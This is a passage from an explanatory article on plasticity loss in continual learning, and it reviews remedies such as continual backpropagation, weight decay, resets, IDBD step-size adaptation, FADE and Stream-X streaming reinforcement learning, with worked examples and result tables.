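Continual backpropagation keeps replacing little-used units with new random ones, one at a time. Each update has four steps:

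1. Make a prediction and adjust the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. For every hidden unit, add 1 to its age and update its utility, a running measure of how much it contributes to the next layer:

   new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |unit's output| × (sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights)
3. Count the units in each layer whose age exceeds a maturity threshold, such as 1,000 updates. Multiply the count by the replacement rate, such as 0.00001, and add the result to the layer's running total.
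4. When the total passes 1, replace the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtract 1 from the total. The new unit gets random incoming weights, drawn as they were at the start of training. Its outgoing weights, utility and age are all 0.

The last layer of the CIFAR-100 network had 512 units. If all are mature, the total rises by 512 × 0.00001 = 0.00512 with each update, so the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 updates.

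Suppose one of these units regularly outputs 2 and has outgoing weights of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. It contributes 2 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1 at each update, and its utility has settled at 1. Just after a replacement, the data change and the unit starts to output 0 for everything. Its utility now falls by 1% per update. The total next passes 1 after 196 updates, when the unit's utility is down to 0.14. If every other mature unit is above 0.2, the algorithm replaces this one. The replacement has almost no effect on the network's output, because the unit was already outputting 0.

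The new unit has fresh incoming weights, and on the next example it outputs 0.8. Its outgoing weights are 0, so it doesn't affect the prediction yet, but gradient descent can change them. With an error of 2 and a step size of 0.1, an outgoing weight that connects directly to the network's output moves from 0 to 0.1 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The unit's utility is then about 0.001, the lowest in the layer. Without the maturity threshold, the algorithm could well discard the unit at the next replacement. The threshold gives it 1,000 updates to become useful, and at this replacement rate it protects about five of the 512 units at any time.

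The utility measure is a rule of thumb based mostly on recent activity. A unit that is inactive for 500 updates keeps less than 1% of its old utility, so a unit that detects snow would have almost no measured utility by midsummer. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does not address forgetting and suggest a longer-term measure of utility as a possible remedy.

The formula is also less suited to units whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Such a unit can get stuck close to 1, where it barely responds to training, yet its large output gives it a high utility. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), which tested the algorithm in robot learning, therefore redefined utility to favour units whose output is further from these limits.

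### The search for a cause

The signs of decline don't explain why networks lose plasticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made plasticity loss worse in the *Nature* experiments, yet none of the three signs was worse than under ordinary training. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2024) cites work showing that for any proposed sign, someone can construct an experiment where it moves the opposite way. *AltNet* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, says the precise cause remains unknown.

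Several groups have focused on weight growth. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) treats unlimited growth as a main cause of the lost ability to learn and proposes scaling the weights back down. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links growth to a shrinking effective step size (the size of a step relative to the weights) and recommends raising it when the network has to learn something new. Both remedies leave the rest of ordinary training in place.

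Wang et al. (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, argue that networks can fail in two opposite ways. In one, the network's internal representations collapse and it can't learn even the training data. In the other, it learns the training data well but becomes so erratic that it does worse on new data. If they are right, a remedy for dead units would do little for a network that trains well but generalises badly.

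Reinforcement learning can itself contribute to a network's loss of learning ability. According to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), gradients shrink in inverse proportion to how long training has run. The paper's remedy is to change how much each stored experience counts when the learner trains from its replay buffer. This doesn't require modifying the network or its units, but it does require a store of experience, which Oak Lab hopes to do without.

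### Simple fixes with equal tuning

New methods often look good because their inventors tune them more carefully than the alternatives. Farias and Jozefiak tuned each method separately for each problem, then reran it with new random seeds. One of the methods was their own, self-normalised resets, so its wins deserve some caution. But they had no obvious stake in whether continual backpropagation beat weight decay.

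The four problems were 2,400 shuffles of the pixels in digit images, 100 rounds of random labels for digits, 50 rounds of random labels for photographs, and 500 pairs from ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy over the last tenth of the tasks, in percent, first with plain gradient descent and then with Adam. "Pull to start" is a version of weight decay that pulls weights towards their initial values instead of zero. Layer normalisation rescales the outputs of each layer.

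| Method | Shuffled digits | Random labels, digits | Random labels, photographs | ImageNet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71 / 64 | 11 / 11 | 18 / 15 | 78 / 58 |
| Weight decay | 82 / 88 | 80 / 95 | 95 / 97 | 83 / 80 |
| Pull to start | 83 / 88 | 91 / 96 | 97 / 98 | 83 / 83 |
| Shrink and perturb | 83 / 88 | 92 / 96 | 97 / 97 | 85 / 81 |
| Layer normalisation | 69 / 66 | 14 / 11 | 96 / 96 | 82 / 58 |
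| Continual backpropagation | 84 / 88 | 95 / 95 | 96 / 33 | 84 / 82 |
| Self-normalised resets | 85 / 88 | 97 / 98 | 99 / 98 | 89 / 85 |

Continual backpropagation is within three points of shrink and perturb in seven of the eight comparisons, and 64 points behind in the other. Compared with weight decay, it is 15 points ahead in one case, 64 points behind in another, and level or at most two points ahead in the rest. With five runs per method, a gap of a point or two is little evidence that one method is better. Layer normalisation solved one problem and had almost no effect on two others.

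Farias and Jozefiak's resets depend on how often each unit normally fires (gives an output above zero). A unit that fires for half of all examples would stay silent for ten in a row only about once in a thousand times, so a short silence is good evidence that it has died. A unit that fires for one example in a hundred must be silent for nearly 700 to give equally strong evidence. Continual backpropagation instead replaces units at a fixed rate, whether or not any have died. Adapting to each unit's firing rate seems to help, since Farias and Jozefiak's resets led or tied for the lead in every column.

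Some of the evidence against continual backpropagation comes from people who developed it. In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2025) tuned six methods by grid search on 1,000 shuffles of the digit images. Continual backpropagation worked in a network with 100 units per layer, but it failed to maintain plasticity once they added layer normalisation, which is standard in the transformer networks behind language models. It also did worse with only ten units per layer. This result poses a difficulty for the big world hypothesis, since an agent much smaller than its world may not have spare units to reinitialise.

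They proposed replacing individual weights instead of whole units, choosing the weights whose removal would change the error least. This worked in all four networks and matched or beat weight decay in three of them.

They then repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with a vision transformer, which applies the design of language models to pictures. The network trained in stages finished nearly ten points behind one trained from scratch. They found that a scaling number inside the layer normalisation had shrunk drastically, weakening the corrections that reached earlier layers. When they rewrote the formula so that this number was 1 plus an adjustable amount, the gap fell to four points. None of the replacement methods narrowed the gap without this change. After it, replacing weights narrowed the gap further but did not close it, and continual backpropagation became unstable on the last task.

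Farias and Jozefiak also found that unit resets did poorly in a vision transformer. On the last tasks of a sequence of ImageNet pairs, continual backpropagation reached 70% training accuracy, against 64% with no remedy, while weight decay reached 81% and pull to start reached 92%. Much of a transformer is attention, which determines which pieces of the input are combined, and methods that reset hidden units don't touch it. The best result, 93%, came from applying weight decay to the attention weights and resets to the units.

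Spectral regularisation, a more selective form of weight decay, penalises how strongly each layer can stretch its input in any direction. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) found that spectral regularisation and shrink-and-perturb did very well on invented text tasks but were unstable on images. Weight decay, by contrast, kept an 18-layer residual network near perfect on random labels but failed on text and in a small four-layer network.

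### Remedies in reinforcement learning

A blunter remedy in reinforcement learning is to reset the whole network from time to time and let it relearn from its replay buffer. The agent performs badly until it has relearned. *AltNet* describes a way to avoid this by keeping several networks and resetting them one at a time, so the others can carry on. The paper also warns that weight decay can worsen the loss of rank, since it pulls all weights towards the same point.

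Full resets need a large buffer of past experience. Dohare and colleagues point out that an agent that stores little or none would start over after each reset. Full resets therefore suit today's buffer-based systems but are of little use to the streaming learner that Sutton and Javed want.

Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use two learners. One changes slowly and keeps what is generally true, such as the map of a city. The other learns quickly and corrects the first for present conditions, such as a road closure. The system decays or wipes the fast learner after each update of the slow one. In a test on a row of seven positions, where rewards changed every 50 episodes, their agent readjusted within five episodes. The researchers told the agent when tasks changed in small tests like this one, but not in the larger ones.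 In the larger tests it also beat several competing methods, including some that work on individual weights. Both learners use temporal-difference updates, so the gain comes from arranging known methods differently.

### Does learning need a random component?

Dohare and colleagues conclude that only algorithms that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely, and that lasting deep learning needs "a random, non-gradient component". If this were right, it would strongly support the new-algorithms view, since no adjustment of settings would be enough.

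The paper's own results don't fully support the claim that maintaining plasticity requires randomness. Weight decay is ordinary gradient descent with an added penalty for large weights, and it has no random part. Yet it maintained plasticity through 5,000 ImageNet tasks and largely maintained it on the ant with changing friction. It failed to prevent the decline on shuffled digits, CIFAR-100 and one of the other simulated robots. So randomness often helps, but the experiments don't show that it is always necessary. "Pull to start" is further evidence of this, because the random initial weights it relies on are drawn only once.

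The type of unit also affects how much plasticity a network loses. *FIRE* (2026) notes that linear networks don't lose plasticity even though they learn by gradient descent, which fits the linear network that kept its score up in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment. The problem therefore comes from combining gradient descent with units that can stop responding. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes choosing better units as another remedy. Dohare and colleagues tried six common types and found some loss with all of them, though much less with ELU than with the most popular type.

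The best theoretical support for their conclusion comes from Farias and Jozefiak, who analysed a single unit that passes on only positive sums. They proved that if an opponent who knows the unit's starting weights chooses what it must learn, gradient descent can keep making substantial errors forever, even with weight decay. With an idealised rule for resetting the unit, the average error shrinks towards that of the best possible weights. This failure is less likely in real networks, because other units can often take over from a dead one and tasks aren't usually chosen to defeat a particular set of weights.

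### Do the tasks resemble real experience?

Experiments that shuffle pixels or assign random labels are useful because they make every task equally hard and keep old knowledge from helping much. But this also makes them unlike real experience, which is easier to learn from because its tasks are related, recur, and usually change gradually.

Liu and Mou tested whether gradual change helps. A small network trained on random labels for digits fell from 100% training accuracy to chance after 50 abrupt task changes. They then added intermediate stages between tasks, in which the old labels faded out as the new ones faded in. With 50 stages per change, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. With two, it still fell, but less than under abrupt change. On text, they got a similar benefit by gradually replacing old examples with new ones, which is close to the mixing of old and new data that defenders of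 the incremental view recommend.

This is good evidence that the usual tests exaggerate the problem. But halfway through each change of labels, the network has to give every label equal probability for every image, so it must unlearn everything before it learns the next task. This may act as a gentle reset. Liu and Mou's supporting proof also assumes that the network is still able to do as well after each small change as before, which won't always hold in a world much bigger than the agent.

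Two experiments in the *Nature* paper suggest that an agent can lose plasticity without abrupt changes if it is much too small for its task or if its own behaviour keeps altering its data. In one, a network with five hidden units had to imitate a fixed network with 100 while the inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time. Its error rose over 3 million examples at every step size, and for the most popular type of unit it reached that of a linear model. In the other, the ant's performance collapsed even though its environment, including the friction, never changed.

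The number of updates in these experiments is realistic for some systems that learn continually. Each ImageNet task involved 3,000 updates, so 2,000 tasks took 6 million. A robot that updated its weights ten times a second would make that many in a week, though it would not meet 2,000 unrelated tasks in that time. A company that adapts a trained model a few times a year rarely changes tasks, and Dohare and colleagues expect little benefit from their method in that setting because plasticity loss builds up over many tasks. Researchers have only recently begun to measure plasticity loss in language models, as in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026).

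### What the simple fixes mean for the dispute

Taken alone, the plasticity results support the incremental view fairly well. In many of these tests, weight decay and gradual mixing recover most of the plasticity that networks lose. Both count as tweaks under the earlier definition, since weight decay is a setting in most training software and gradual mixing is a change of data. Larger networks also help, but size alone does not solve the problem. The methods that do better, such as resets, are borderline cases between a tweak and a new algorithm.

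Sutton and Dohare said in the slides for a talk on *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that deep learning does not work for continual learning, but that better algorithms are "not hard to find" and simple changes such as continual backpropagation are enough. That is hard to reconcile with the July statement that current methods need fundamentally new ideas rather than more tweaks, unless the new ideas are for other problems. Forgetting is an obvious candidate, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think that replacing weights or units probably makes it worse by erasing whatever is not currently useful.

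The simple fixes also depend on careful tuning, which the accuracy figures don't show. In the ImageNet experiment, the researchers chose each method's settings by its average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks, which is impossible for an agent whose future tasks haven't happened yet. Farias and Jozefiak found that making pull to start, shrink and perturb or continual backpropagation ten times stronger than its best setting could lower accuracy by 72 points or more. Their own resets lost at most two points across the range of settings they tried, except on one problem. An agent that learns for years needs a method that either works across a wide range of settings or adjusts itself as it learns, as Sutton's per-weight step sizes are meant to do.

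## Experiments: giving each weight its own step size

Sutton proposes to solve the tuning problem by having the agent learn a separate step size for each weight, using the same errors that train the weights. His OaK design does this for every weight it learns, according to the NeurIPS talk abstract. His 1992 method for learning step sizes works well on small artificial problems with a single layer of weights. There is much less evidence that this approach works in networks with many layers, which Oak Lab needs.

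### The case against one step size

Sutton (1986) pointed out in *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks* that gradient descent makes its largest changes to the weights that already matter most. In his example, an output unit receives signals from three hidden units through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. The third unit has the most influence, presumably because it has formed a feature that the network needs. When the network has to learn something new, gradient descent changes that unit's incoming weights about ten times as much as the second unit's and 100 times as much as the first's. It therefore alters the most useful feature and barely changes the first unit, which it could have changed with little effect on what the network already does.

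Sutton called this interference. He suggested giving each weight its own step size and building new features from unused units. Forty years later, he described the same two-part solution to Sequoia's hosts.

Oak Lab's current complaint is mostly about noise. Suppose the bus network has 1,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and only one is related to delays. After an error of 10 minutes, gradient descent changes all 1,000 weights by the same amount, so the useful input gets a thousandth of the credit. The step size must also be tiny, because at 0.001 the changes together cancel the whole error on that example, and anything larger overshoots. The useful weight therefore moves by at most 0.01, while the other 999 weights change to fit a coincidence, which will distort the next prediction. A learner that gave the useful input a step size of 0.5 and the rest 0 would halve the error with every example.

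Ordinary training gets around this by averaging over many examples, which tends to cancel out the useless changes. That is harder for a learner that processes each experience only once and doesn't store it.

### What Adam fixes

Many networks already have a separate step size for each weight because they learn with Adam, which *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues) calls the de facto standard for several uses of deep learning. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. If one input is in metres and another in kilometres, the gradients of their weights differ enormously, but Adam moves both weights at a similar pace. Sutton made a similar suggestion in 1986, which was to scale the steps so that all weights change by the same amount.

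Adam doesn't help with the 1,000 inputs, however. The inputs are all the same size and share the same error, so these estimates are equal and every weight gets the same step size. Adam's momentum, which averages recent gradients, only spreads each correction over several updates, and the weights on the noise inputs still get their full share of it.

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with two inputs. The correct weight for the first was always 0, while the correct weight for the second was either 1 or −1 and had an even chance of flipping every 20 examples. The best step sizes were 0 for the first and about 0.33 for the second. RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, raised or lowered both step sizes nearly together. In two of three runs, it ended further from the best pair than it had started. Adam behaved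 similarly.

In their other test, the learner tracked a drifting quantity, like the typical delay on the bus route, while the speed of the drift changed every 50,000 examples. On the bus route, the best step size rose from about 0.095 to 0.62 when the drift sped up. RMSProp instead took smaller steps, because it divides by the size of recent gradients, and faster drift causes larger errors and so larger gradients.

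### How IDBD works

The algorithm in Sutton (1992), *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, is called IDBD, short for Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta. For each weight wᵢ it stores two more numbers: the logarithm of the step size, βᵢ, and a trace, hᵢ, which starts at 0. For every example, it makes these updates in order:

1. error: δ = y* − y
2. log step size: βᵢ becomes βᵢ + θ · δ · xᵢ · hᵢ
3. step size: αᵢ = e^βᵢ
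4. weight: wᵢ becomes wᵢ + αᵢ · δ · xᵢ
5. trace: hᵢ becomes hᵢ · (1 − αᵢ · xᵢ²) + αᵢ · δ · xᵢ, with the bracket set to 0 if it is negative

The meta-step size, θ, is a fixed number that sets how fast the step sizes change. Storing the logarithm of each step size keeps the step size positive and makes each adjustment multiply it, so it can change by a large factor in a few updates.

The product δ · xᵢ is the correction to the weight implied by the current example, and the trace is a fading total of recent changes to the weight. If the two have the same sign, the weight has been moving in the right direction but not far enough. Larger steps would have left a smaller error now, so IDBD raises the step size. If the signs differ, the recent changes went too far or followed noise, so IDBD lowers it.

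The trace estimates how much higher the weight would be now if its log step size had been slightly higher all along. A higher log step size makes the latest change larger, which gives the term αᵢ · δ · xᵢ. It would also have moved the weight further already, leaving a smaller error to correct, so the old trace is multiplied by 1 − αᵢ · xᵢ². Step 2 is then ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, applied to the log step size instead of the weight. The calculation ignores how one weight's step size affects the other weights, which reduces the computation needed.

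Sutton interpreted this as a form of cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. Each new example tests the current step sizes before the network trains on it.

### Four days on the bus

Suppose a bus runs 4 minutes later than average in rush hour and 4 minutes earlier than average at other times. The first input is 1 in rush hour and −1 otherwise. The second is 1 if the bus's plate number is even and −1 if it is odd, which is unrelated to how late the bus runs. The correct weights are 4 and 0. Both weights start at 0, both step sizes start at 0.1, and the meta-step size is 0.1. In each cell with two numbers, the first is for rush hour and the second for the number plate.

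| Day | Inputs | Error | Corrections | Step sizes | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 4.00 | 4.00, 4.00 | 0.100, 0.100 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 4.00 | 4.00, −4.00 | 0.117, 0.085 | 0.87, 0.06 |
| 3 | −1, −1 | −3.07 | 3.07, 3.07 | 0.151, 0.086 | 1.33, 0.32 |
| 4 | −1, 1 | −2.99 | 2.99, −2.99 | 0.214, 0.079 | 1.97, 0.09 |

On day 1 both traces are 0, so the step sizes stay the same and each weight rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Each trace is now 0.4. On day 2 the rush-hour correction is 4 again, so the log of the rush-hour step size rises by 0.1 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes the step size 17% larger. The number-plate correction is −4, so the number-plate step size falls by 15%.

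By day 4 the step size for rush hour has more than doubled and its weight has reached 1.97, compared with 1.44 under a fixed step size of 0.1. The number-plate weight would have returned to exactly 0 with the fixed step size, because its corrections cancel in pairs in this sequence. The benefit over these four days is therefore that the rush-hour weight grows faster. Over a longer run with irregular coincidences, a small step size for the useless input also keeps its weight from drifting.

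### Results on invented problems

The standard test for IDBD has 20 inputs, all random numbers drawn from the same distribution. Fifteen of them have a correct weight of 0, and the other five have a correct weight of 1 or −1. After every 20 examples, one of the five nonzero weights flips sign.

Degris and colleagues ran the test for 200,000 examples. IDBD did as well as a version of gradient descent that used advance information about which weights never change. Adam did slightly worse than ordinary gradient descent. IDBD also followed the best step size closely in the drift test, where the other methods failed.

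*Learning to Forget* reports a new run of the 20-input test. This is the nearest thing to an independent check, though one of the paper's three authors is from Sutton's own university. With each method tuned separately and results averaged over ten runs, the mean squared error was 3.63 for gradient descent and 1.49 for IDBD. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 5, so gradient descent removed about a quarter of the avoidable error and IDBD about 70%. Adding random noise to the targets, which makes an error of at least 1 unavoidable, raised the errors to 5.12 for gradient descent and 2.94 for IDBD.

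The gain is therefore large and repeatable, but the problem suits IDBD very well. Most inputs are useless, the useful ones stay useful, and all inputs have the same scale, so Adam's scaling doesn't help. Real data seldom separate so clearly into useful and useless inputs.

The test also provides little evidence about forgetting. Every input is active in every example, so every weight is constantly checked against new data, whereas catastrophic forgetting affects knowledge that the current data do not test. Sutton expects tiny step sizes to protect most of a network's weights from new examples. That is plausible for weights whose correct values stay the same, but these experiments did not include a retest of an old task.

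Protecting a weight by shrinking its step size also makes the weight slower to change when it needs to. Suppose a step size has fallen to 0.001 over a long quiet period, and then the world changes and produces a steady error of 4. With a meta-step size of 0.1, IDBD needs roughly 50 updates to bring the step size back to 0.1, because a tiny step size also keeps the trace tiny. That delay would be harmless when learning a bus timetable, but it might matter a lot for a robot adapting to a damaged leg.

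### From one layer to a deep network

IDBD requires choosing a meta-step size instead of a step size. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019), which Sutton co-wrote, acknowledges this but argues that IDBD is still an improvement because, when tuned, it outperforms methods that can't adapt their step sizes.

The meta-step size is hard to choose. If all the targets become ten times larger, so do the error and the trace, so the change in the log step size becomes 100 times larger. Degris and colleagues repeated the 20-input test with correct weights of ±0.1 and ±10 as well as ±1, and the best meta-step size shifted by five orders of magnitude. The best step size for ordinary gradient descent did not change. In a deep network, gradients differ in size between layers and change during training, so one meta-step size is unlikely to suit all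 of them.

Step sizes can also grow too large. A long series of weight changes in the same direction enlarges the trace, which enlarges the step size, which enlarges the trace further. *Learning to Accelerate by the Methods of Step-size Planning* (2022) gives the upper limit on a weight's step size as 1/xᵢ², where xᵢ is the weight's input. If the input is 2 and the step size is 1, an error of 1 raises the weight by 2 and the prediction by 4, so the new error is −3. At the limit of 0.25, the same update removes the error exactly. In 1992 Sutton proposed capping both the step size and the adjustments to its logarithm, but that adds two more settings to tune. Autostep, a 2012 extension by Sutton and others, largely removes the need to tune the meta-step size.

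A bigger difficulty is that weights in a deep network affect the error through one another. *MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) derives a general method for learning step sizes, of which IDBD is a special case. The general method uses a table of how the gradient for each weight changes when any weight moves. IDBD keeps only the diagonal, which holds each weight's effect on its own gradient. This saves a lot of computation, since the full table for a network of 290,000 weights has more than 80 billion entries. But in a network with hidden layers, the discarded entries may hold much of the important information.

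*TIDBD* (2018) extends IDBD to temporal-difference learning, the kind of learning the delivery robot used, and describes the result as a simple form of representation learning. If the step size for a useless input falls to almost nothing, the learner in effect ignores that input. In 2024, Degris and colleagues still called practical step-size optimisation for deep networks an open question. They thought the most promising route was to combine IDBD with Adam's rescaling.

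### NetworkIDBD

Oak Lab's first research post proposes a neural version, NetworkIDBD. According to The Next Web, the method gives credit only to signals that help predict something, and in the company's tests it learned the real pattern in data where gradient descent mostly learned noise.

The Next Web doesn't give network sizes, error figures or a description of the test data. The only result it reports is a comparison with ordinary gradient descent, which is a weaker test than a comparison with well-tuned Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues found that gradient descent tends towards simpler solutions than Adam does, so beating one in a network does not imply beating the other.

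This is a company's account of its own method, so it is weak evidence that NetworkIDBD works and almost no evidence that it works at scale. No one seems to have tested it independently so far. The founders' argument about noise is sound for a single layer, as the 20-input test confirms, but the case for deep networks still needs results that outsiders can check.

### Learning how fast to forget

Step sizes control how quickly a weight takes in new information, but not how quickly it loses old information. Weight decay controls that, but developers usually choose one rate of decay for the whole network and keep it fixed. Published in April 2026, *Learning to Forget* introduces FADE (Forgetting through Adaptive Decay), which learns a separate rate, λᵢ, for each weight. It uses the same approach as IDBD, with a stored logarithm γᵢ and a trace gᵢ:

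- decay rate: γᵢ becomes γᵢ + θ · δ · xᵢ · gᵢ, and λᵢ = e^γᵢ
- trace: gᵢ becomes gᵢ · (1 − λᵢ − α · xᵢ²) − λᵢ · wᵢ, with the bracket again set to 0 if it is negative
- weight: wᵢ becomes (1 − λᵢ) · wᵢ + α · δ · xᵢ

Suppose a weight is 2, its decay rate is 0.1 and its trace is −0.2. The trace is negative because more decay would have made the weight smaller. If the correction from the current example is 3, the weight should be larger, so decay has been moving it the wrong way. With a meta-step size of 0.1, the logarithm of the decay rate changes by 0.1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.06, and the decay rate falls to 0.094. If the correction is −3 instead, the decay rate rises to 0.106.

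On the 20-input test, FADE with an ordinary step size scored 1.65, a little worse than IDBD. Combining FADE and IDBD scored 1.25, the best result of any method. The decay rates for useless inputs settled near 0.9, so those weights lost almost all of their value at each update. The rates for useful inputs settled near 0.02, so those weights kept information from about the last 50 examples.

The researchers then tried networks with hidden layers, but applied FADE only to the last layer, where its equations hold exactly. In one test, a network with 32 inputs, 256 hidden units and 20 outputs had to imitate another network of the same design. Some of that network's outputs never changed, while others changed every 500 or every 7,500 examples. FADE's error was 0.0073, about half the 0.0138 of AdamW, the usual combination of Adam with weight decay. But using a fixed, well-chosen decay rate on only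 the last layer already gave an error of 0.0099.

The comparison is even closer on a stream of handwritten characters in 47 classes. The network updated on one image per step, and the researchers reshuffled the class labels every 2,500 steps, 2,000 times in all. AdamW averaged 37% accuracy, and the best method from earlier work averaged 61%. FADE reached 81%, but a well-chosen fixed decay rate on the last layer reached 80%. The table shows average accuracy for each starting rate, with FADE's meta-step size at 0.5.

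| Starting decay rate | Fixed | Learned by FADE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 80% | 81% |
| 0.0001 | 78% | 80% |
| 0.00001 | 53% | 74% |

Most of the improvement over AdamW therefore comes from a simple change of setting that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had included in earlier comparisons. By the earlier definition this is a tweak, and it supports the incremental view. FADE adds robustness to a bad starting guess, which matters more to an agent that has to run for years without tuning. When about half of the labels stayed the same throughout, which is closer to real experience, FADE's lead over the best fixed rate grew, but only to 1.6 points.

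The most important result for Oak Lab's ambitions is that FADE failed when the researchers applied its equations to every layer. Accuracy fell from 81% to 54%, and the method became sensitive to its starting values again. The researchers concluded that the approximation borrowed from IDBD is not good enough for hidden layers. In the character network, FADE successfully learned decay only for the last layer, which has about 7,000 of the network's 290,000 or so weights. NetworkIDBD may use a better approximation, but copying the equations of the one-layer method is not enough to extend it to a deep network.

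### Cost, and the need to start again

During training, IDBD needs about as much computation and memory as Adam, since each stores two extra numbers per weight. FADE also stores two, so using it with IDBD means storing four.

Developers can discard Adam's extra numbers once they freeze a model for release, but a network that continues to learn with IDBD must keep its step sizes and traces. Oak Lab's trillion-weight agent would have to store three trillion numbers, or about 12 terabytes at four bytes each, compared with four terabytes for a frozen model of the same size. The extra memory makes the goal of 20 watts harder to reach, though Oak Lab expects to save far more by not storing and replaying data.

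Javed told Sequoia Capital's hosts that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these algorithms, and IDBD shows why. It sets each weight's step size from the history of that weight's corrections, which a finished model doesn't include. An engineer could start every weight with the same small step size and let IDBD adjust the step sizes from there, but at first new examples would change valuable weights as easily as useless ones.

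One compromise might be to run some of the original training data through the finished model again so that the step sizes can adjust before release. If this worked, developers could add learned step sizes to existing models without retraining them from scratch. If Javed is right that it would not, testing learned step sizes in a large language model requires a full training run, which is a large investment in a method whose published successes involve 20 inputs or the last layer of a small network.

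## Experiments: reinforcement learning from a single stream

Oak Lab wants its agents to learn without storing their experience. Reinforcement learning began this way, and the delivery robot's temporal-difference update needs only the latest step. But when researchers combined such updates with deep networks, learning usually became unstable or failed. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) calls this failure the stream barrier and shows how to overcome it with a few changes to ordinary deep learning. Agents can now learn some difficult tasks from a single stream of experience, though nearly all the evidence comes from video games and simulated robots.

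### Why agents came to store their experience

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image. It kept its latest million steps in a replay buffer and trained on small random batches of them. It also used a target network, an older copy of the main network that it updated only occasionally.

The buffer helps because consecutive experiences are alike. While the delivery robot drives down one long street, every update concerns that street. The network uses the same weights for every street, so the robot's estimates for the other streets drift. Random draws from a buffer mix many streets into each update. Averaging over a batch of 256 independent examples also cuts the noise to a sixteenth of that in a single example, whereas a streaming learner has to update on each example by itself, however unusual it is.

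The target network addresses a problem specific to temporal-difference learning, where the learner computes its own targets. In the earlier example, one update raised the robot's estimate for its corner from 4 to 4.2, towards a target of 6. If the next corner looks similar to the network, the same update might raise that corner's value from 5 to 5.18. The target would then be 6.18, and the gap of 2 would have shrunk by only 0.02. The target network, an older copy of the network, keeps the target at 6 while the estimate catches up.

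Storage has two further attractions. The agent can learn from each experience many times, and graphics processors handle large batches efficiently.

Elsayed and colleagues removed these aids by cutting the buffer and batch to a single step in DQN, PPO (the method that trained the simulated ant) and SAC, a popular method for controlling robots that relies on a large replay buffer. The stripped-down DQN failed quickly in every Atari game they showed. Classic streaming methods also struggled to train deep networks. On some simulated robots, one of them diverged, meaning that its numbers grew out of control, even at a step size of 0.00000000001. But on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, both the stripped-down DQN and a classic streaming method learned.

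### The Stream-X algorithms

Stream-X is a family of classic reinforcement learning algorithms, each with the same modifications. Stream-TD predicts values, Stream-Q learns the value of each possible action, and Stream-AC learns a policy and a value estimate.

The first modification is sparse initialisation, which sets 90% of the starting weights to 0. Each unit then responds to only a tenth of its inputs, so dissimilar situations tend to activate different units. Learning about one situation therefore interferes less with what the network has learned about others. Training can change the weights that start at 0.

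Eligibility traces, which date from the 1980s, let one event teach the agent about several earlier steps. For each weight, the agent keeps a fading total of how strongly that weight influenced recent predictions:

new trace = 0.99 × 0.8 × old trace + the weight's influence on the current prediction

When an error arrives, the agent changes each weight in proportion to its trace. If the delivery robot finds an unexpected reward, the corner it has just left gets full credit, the corner before that gets 79%, and a corner ten steps back gets about 10%. Without traces, credit would move back only one corner each time the robot passed. The trace stores one number per weight and no past observations.

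But traces can grow large, and a large trace combined with a large error can wreck a network in one update. Stream-X therefore limits how far an update can go, an idea that came out of efforts to make IDBD stable. The 2024 version sets one step size for the whole network at each update:

step size = 1 / max(1, κ × max(|δ|, 1) × S)

Here δ is the error, S is the sum of the absolute values of all the traces, and κ is 2 for the value network and 3 for the policy. Suppose the error in the value network is 2 and S is 50. The step size is 1 / (2 × 2 × 50) = 0.005, and the weights move by a total of 0.005 × 2 × 50 = 0.5. If the error is 20 instead, the step size falls to 0.0005 and the total movement is still 0.5. The researchers assume that changing a weight by some amount changes the error by no more than that amount. Under this assumption, an update to the value network removes at most half the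 error, so it can't overshoot, meaning move so far that the error changes sign. The assumption is reasonable when successive observations are similar, but nothing guarantees it.

The remaining modifications keep numbers in a steady range. The agent rescales its observations and rewards using running averages, which it can update without storing past data. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network.

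Elsayed and colleagues removed these parts from Stream-AC one at a time and found that no single part explained its success. When they replaced the limit on updates with a well-tuned Adam, or stopped rescaling the data, the agent no longer improved. It did much worse without layer normalisation and learned more slowly without sparse initialisation.

### Scores against methods that store data

In the 2024 experiments, Stream-AC learned in fewer steps than PPO on three simulated robots, including the ant. Over 20 million steps, Stream-AC kept improving, while PPO got worse on every task compared and SAC got worse on one. On the hard simulated dog tasks, where SAC diverged, Stream-AC achieved the best results of any method without a learned world model. On Atari, Stream-Q beat DQN in nine games and lost in six, but this comparison is rough because the DQN scores came from a 2018 study with somewhat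 easier game settings.

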